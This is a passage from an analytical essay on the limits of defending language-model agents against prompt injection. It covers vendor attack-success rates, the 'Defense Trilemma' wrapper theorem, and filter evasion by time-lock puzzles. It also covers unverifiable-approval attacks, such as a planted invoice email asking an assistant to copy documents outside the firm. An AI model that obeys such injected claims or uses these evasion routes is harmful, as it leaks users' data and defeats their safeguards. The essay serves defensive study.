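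Bruce Schneier's position is less clear. In 2024 he expected that "someday" a researcher would find a way to separate the data and control paths, according to Slashdot's *Bruce Schneier Reminds LLM Engineers About the Risks of Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities*. In the January 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, he and Barath Raghavan call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but in the next paragraph they say they "honestly don't know" whether anyone can build an immune model that takes trusted commands and untrusted input through the same channel. The second statement is more careful and fits their claim elsewhere in the essay that general safeguards are impossible with today's models. OWASP's Ariel Fogel was also speaking about the present when he called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

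Other researchers expect good design to be enough, in the sense that it can limit the harm a fooled model does. Willison (2026) agrees with Johann Rehberger that the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker is in a sandbox, an isolated environment, here with restricted network access and no passwords or keys inside. CaMeL guarantees limits on the actions untrusted text can add, but leaves the model as easy to fool as before. David C reports a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, after opening the invoice, the clerk's assistant could do only what the supplier could do. The stranger's sentence would be harmless, but the assistant couldn't check the invoice against the firm's records.

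The companies that rely on training and the researchers who rely on design disagree mainly about where to put the effort, and neither group promises a model that nobody can fool.

### Eliminated, rare or harmless

A simple formula separates the claims. If attackers make n attempts, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a success does harm h on average, then

expected harm = n × p × h

Eliminating prompt injection would mean p = 0 for every possible attack. According to the statements above, this is unlikely or unproven, but a system can be acceptable with p above zero if p or h is small. If 1% of attacks on a refund bot succeed and the bot can refund at most €20, a thousand attempts would cost the shop about €200 at most. An email assistant with the same p and access to the firm's whole archive is a much greater risk.

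Fairly good evidence suggests that vendors can make attacks less likely to succeed. In Anthropic's browser tests of November 2025, an attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts per environment succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 without added safeguards, and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. Anthropic said that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk.

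By July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* had reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That result depended on Auto Mode, which scans incoming content and blocks dangerous actions. Without it, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be consistent with a true success rate of around 2%. In a broader test by Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts. These results suggest that success is rare, at least for known kinds of attack, but they don't show that prompt injection is solved. Anthropic tells users in its guidance that Claude in Chrome "still carries inherent risks".

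A defender can lower h without improving the model, by stopping an attack at one of the later stages that Brodt and colleagues describe.

### The defence trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved that one kind of defence can't be perfect. They studied wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Their theorem uses these terms:

- X is the space of all possible prompts. It is connected if it is all in one piece, with no gap that splits it in two.
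- f(x) is the risk score of prompt x, and τ is a threshold. A prompt is safe if f(x) < τ. The score is continuous, so a small change in the prompt changes it only slightly.
- D is the defence, which turns prompt x into D(x). It is continuous if similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- D is utility-preserving if it leaves every safe prompt unchanged, so D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
- D is complete if the rewritten prompt is always safe, so f(D(x)) < τ for every x.

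If X is connected and contains prompts on both sides of the threshold, no defence can be continuous, utility-preserving and complete. (X must also meet a technical condition that holds in any space with an ordinary notion of distance.)

In the simplest case, the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, the risk of prompt x is f(x) = x, and a prompt is safe if its risk is below 0.5.

1. The defence must leave safe prompts alone, so D(0.4) = 0.4, D(0.49) = 0.49, D(0.499) = 0.499, and so on.
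2. These prompts get closer and closer to 0.5. Because D is continuous, their rewrites must get closer and closer to D(0.5).
3. The rewrites are the prompts themselves, which approach 0.5. So D(0.5) = 0.5.
4. The risk at 0.5 is 0.5, which is not below the threshold. The defence has let through a prompt that isn't safe.

The general proof works the same way. If a continuous defence leaves every prompt in a sequence unchanged, it also leaves the sequence's limit unchanged. In a connected space, some sequence of safe prompts has a limit just outside the safe region, so a defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged has to leave that limit unchanged too.

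A defence can have any two of the three properties, as these examples on the line show.

| Defence | Continuous | Leaves safe prompts unchanged | Makes every prompt safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 up, replace x with 1 − x | Yes | Yes | No, it fails at 0.5 |
| From 0.5 up, replace x with 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replace every prompt with 0 | Yes | No | Yes |

The first defence shows how little the basic theorem requires. It turns 0.6 into 0.4 and 0.9 into 0.1, so every prompt above the threshold becomes safe. It fails only at 0.5, which is exactly the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that such a failure is harmless if the model behaves benignly at the threshold, for example by politely refusing.

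They have two stronger results. Suppose the risk changes by at most L, and the rewritten prompt moves by at most K, for each unit of distance between prompts. Then for a prompt at distance δ from the unchanged point,

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L·K·δ

On the line with the first defence, L and K are both 1, so a prompt at 0.51 can't end up below 0.49, and the defence makes it only just safe.

The strongest result says that some prompts stay clearly above the threshold if

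G > ℓ(K + 1)

where G is how steeply the risk rises at the edge of the safe region, and ℓ is the most that the defence changes the risk for each unit of distance it moves a prompt. This can't happen on the line, where the first defence has G = ℓ = 1. It can happen in a space with more dimensions if the defence moves prompts in directions that hardly reduce the risk.

Bhatt and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They mapped prompts on a grid by how indirectly they asked for unsafe content and how much they appealed to authority. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were above the threshold. They then applied a smooth defence that moved points almost parallel to the lines of equal risk. The theorem predicted that three specific cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. A discontinuous defence, which the theorem does not rule out, moved each unsafe point up to eight cells,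 in effect to the nearest safe one, and left no unsafe cells.

The experiment therefore agrees with the theorem and also shows a way round it. But both defences moved points on a map rather than rewriting text. The map also measured requests for unsafe content, which is closer to jailbreaking than to injection.

The choice of threshold also matters. On an earlier map of GPT-5 Mini, no prompt scored above 0.5, so the theorem did not apply at that threshold. In a small new test with the threshold at 0.3, half of the 14 filled cells were unsafe.

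### Is text continuous and connected?

Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, so the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Lean can't check whether real prompts satisfy those assumptions.

Taken literally, they don't, because text consists of separate tokens, and no prompt lies halfway between "pay the invoice" and "do not pay the invoice". A finite set of separate points isn't connected, and a defence on such a set can have all three properties. The paper gives the smallest example, with one safe prompt, one unsafe prompt, and a defence that turns both into the safe one.

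Bhatt and colleagues answer that any finite set of observed scores fits some continuous function on a connected space, and that the theorem holds for every such function. This is true, but the point where the defence fails may not correspond to any text. Suppose the only real prompts on the line are at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The first defence in the table makes them all safe. It still fails at 0.5, but there is no prompt there for an attacker to use. A language model accepts so many possible texts that some probably lie very close to the edge, so the continuous picture may be a useful approximation, but it isn't a proof about text.

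Continuity is also a more natural assumption for a model than for a defence. A model's output probabilities vary smoothly with its input vectors, but a defence can be deliberately discontinuous, such as a filter that rejects any input scoring above a cutoff.

The paper also has a result for finite sets that needs neither assumption. A defence is injective if it never turns two different prompts into the same one. An injective defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged can't make any unsafe prompt safe. If it turned an attack into a safe prompt s, it would also leave s unchanged, so two different prompts would both become s. A defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe therefore has to turn some different prompts into the same one.

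This result applies to text, but it is hardly an obstacle. A filter that replaces every attack with a notice that it removed something makes thousands of different prompts identical, and nobody would object to that. Bhatt and colleagues say such a defence works by losing information. A firm should therefore log the original text before the filter changes it, so that investigators can see what the attacker wrote.

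The theorem also shows that a wrapper can't be complete even if it may reword safe prompts without changing their risk, or rewrite prompts at random as long as the average risk varies continuously. But Bhatt and colleagues exclude training, changes to the model's architecture, blocklists and other discontinuous classifiers, checks on the output, refusals, combinations of defences, and human review. These exclusions cover nearly every defence that developers use against prompt injection. The theorem rules out a single smooth rewriting step that cleans every prompt and never changes a harmless one.

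### Proofs about filters and shared representations

The trilemma doesn't apply to a classifier that accepts or rejects prompts, but *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a limit that does. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that take a minimum amount of computing time to open. An attacker can lock a harmful request inside one. A model with enough time can open the puzzle, but a much faster filter can't, and it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. So if time-lock puzzles exist, some harmful prompts can get past any filter that runs significantly faster than the model.

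The theorem shows that at least one model has this weakness, not that every model does. It doesn't cover filters as slow as the model, though these would be expensive to run. It also doesn't cover limits on what the model can do afterwards. If the clerk's assistant can send email only to colleagues, the software can block the copy without solving any puzzle.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that when instructions and data share one internal representation, no mechanism working only within that representation can guarantee that outside text never takes control. The proof assumes that the model's weights don't happen to cancel out every adversarial change, which is plausible given how many attacks have worked. The paper describes the result as ruling out perfect prevention, and recommends layered defences and restricted privileges.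 The theorem might not apply to a different architecture. ASIDE, for example, uses different vectors for data and instructions, although many attacks on it still succeeded.

### Claims that an agent can't check

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give an argument that would hold for any architecture. If a true statement would justify an action, an attacker can make the same statement falsely. An agent that can't check whether such statements are true must either accept them and obey some attackers, or reject them and block some legitimate requests.

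For example, the supplier's email might say that the clerk approved a copy for an outside address. A rule that allows copies whenever an email reports an approval also allows them when the report is false, while a rule that never allows them blocks copies the clerk really did approve. The same problem arises with appeals to the user's interests. An email may ask the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday. Confirming helps the user if that is true, but an attacker can write the same sentence when it is false.

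The November 2026 revision of their paper adds a short proof. Consider two states of the world. In one, the clerk approved the copy by telephone. In the other, the supplier made the approval up. The assistant sees exactly the same thing in both, so it sends the copy with the same probability p in both. Then

chance of obeying the attack + chance of blocking the legitimate request = p + (1 − p) = 1

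At least one of the two errors must have a probability of 50% or more. If the assistant always follows a fixed rule, one of them is certain. A more intelligent model would do no better, because it would have the same information.

The theorem doesn't specify how often such cases arise or how much each error costs. Suppose one claim of approval in 100 is false, a leaked document costs the firm €10,000, and a wrongly refused request costs €20. Accepting every claim would cost €100 per claim on average, and rejecting every claim would cost €19.80. The firm should therefore reject them all, which stops this attack but means refusing legitimate requests.

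Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that their theorem applies only if the two states look the same to the agent. They don't claim that every deployment has such a pair.

### Outside checks and ordinary fraud

Verification, such as checking for the clerk's own record of an approval, can make the two states look different, in which case the theorem no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that an attacker can invent an unlimited range of contexts, while each verification method covers only some.

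That reply is weaker than it looks for actions such as payments, because a firm can decide which claims count. If only the clerk's own record can authorise a copy, the firm doesn't have to check every story a supplier might tell. A genuine approval by telephone then has to wait until the clerk records it. The assistant still wrongly blocks a legitimate request, as the theorem implies it must, but the result is only a short delay.

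The reply is stronger where the user wants the agent to use its judgement. No official record shows whether a client is really impatient or which of two suppliers is exaggerating, and a firm that required an official record for every decision would have little use for the agent. Anthropic told NIST that if people have to approve every action, much of the efficiency disappears and they might as well do the work themselves. Anthropic explains that Claude Code can avoid repeated requests by asking users to approve a whole plan at once. But a user who approves the plan before the assistant opens the invoice can't yet judge whether to believe its contents.

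Human organisations face the same problem and haven't eliminated fraud either. They limit what each employee can do, as in OpenAI's example of capped refunds, and give employees someone to ask. Schneier and Raghavan list approvals, escalation paths, instinct and social norms among an ordinary fast-food worker's defences. These defences fail when a criminal controls what the victim checks. In the "big store" cons of the Depression, teams of swindlers set up entire fake businesses, so victims who looked around saw nothing wrong. An agent is in a similar position when it compares one planted document with another.

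The comparison supports the view that a firm can tolerate an imperfect agent, but it doesn't show that today's agents are as safe as employees. Schneier and Raghavan consider current models far more gullible than people, and easily swayed by flattery or false urgency. Attacks on models are also easier to repeat. A swindler has to persuade each clerk separately, while an email that fools one copy of a model may fool many others. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's best emails often worked on other companies' models too. On the other hand, software can apply a spending limit to each of an agent's actions, which few employers manage with their staff.

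Schneier and Raghavan suspect that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. For a drive-through restaurant, they would choose fast and secure, using a model that is trained narrowly on food orders and passes anything else to a manager. They offer no proof, and the limit may not be strict. But it fits Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem, since an agent that can take the time to ask the clerk doesn't have to guess whether the approval is real.
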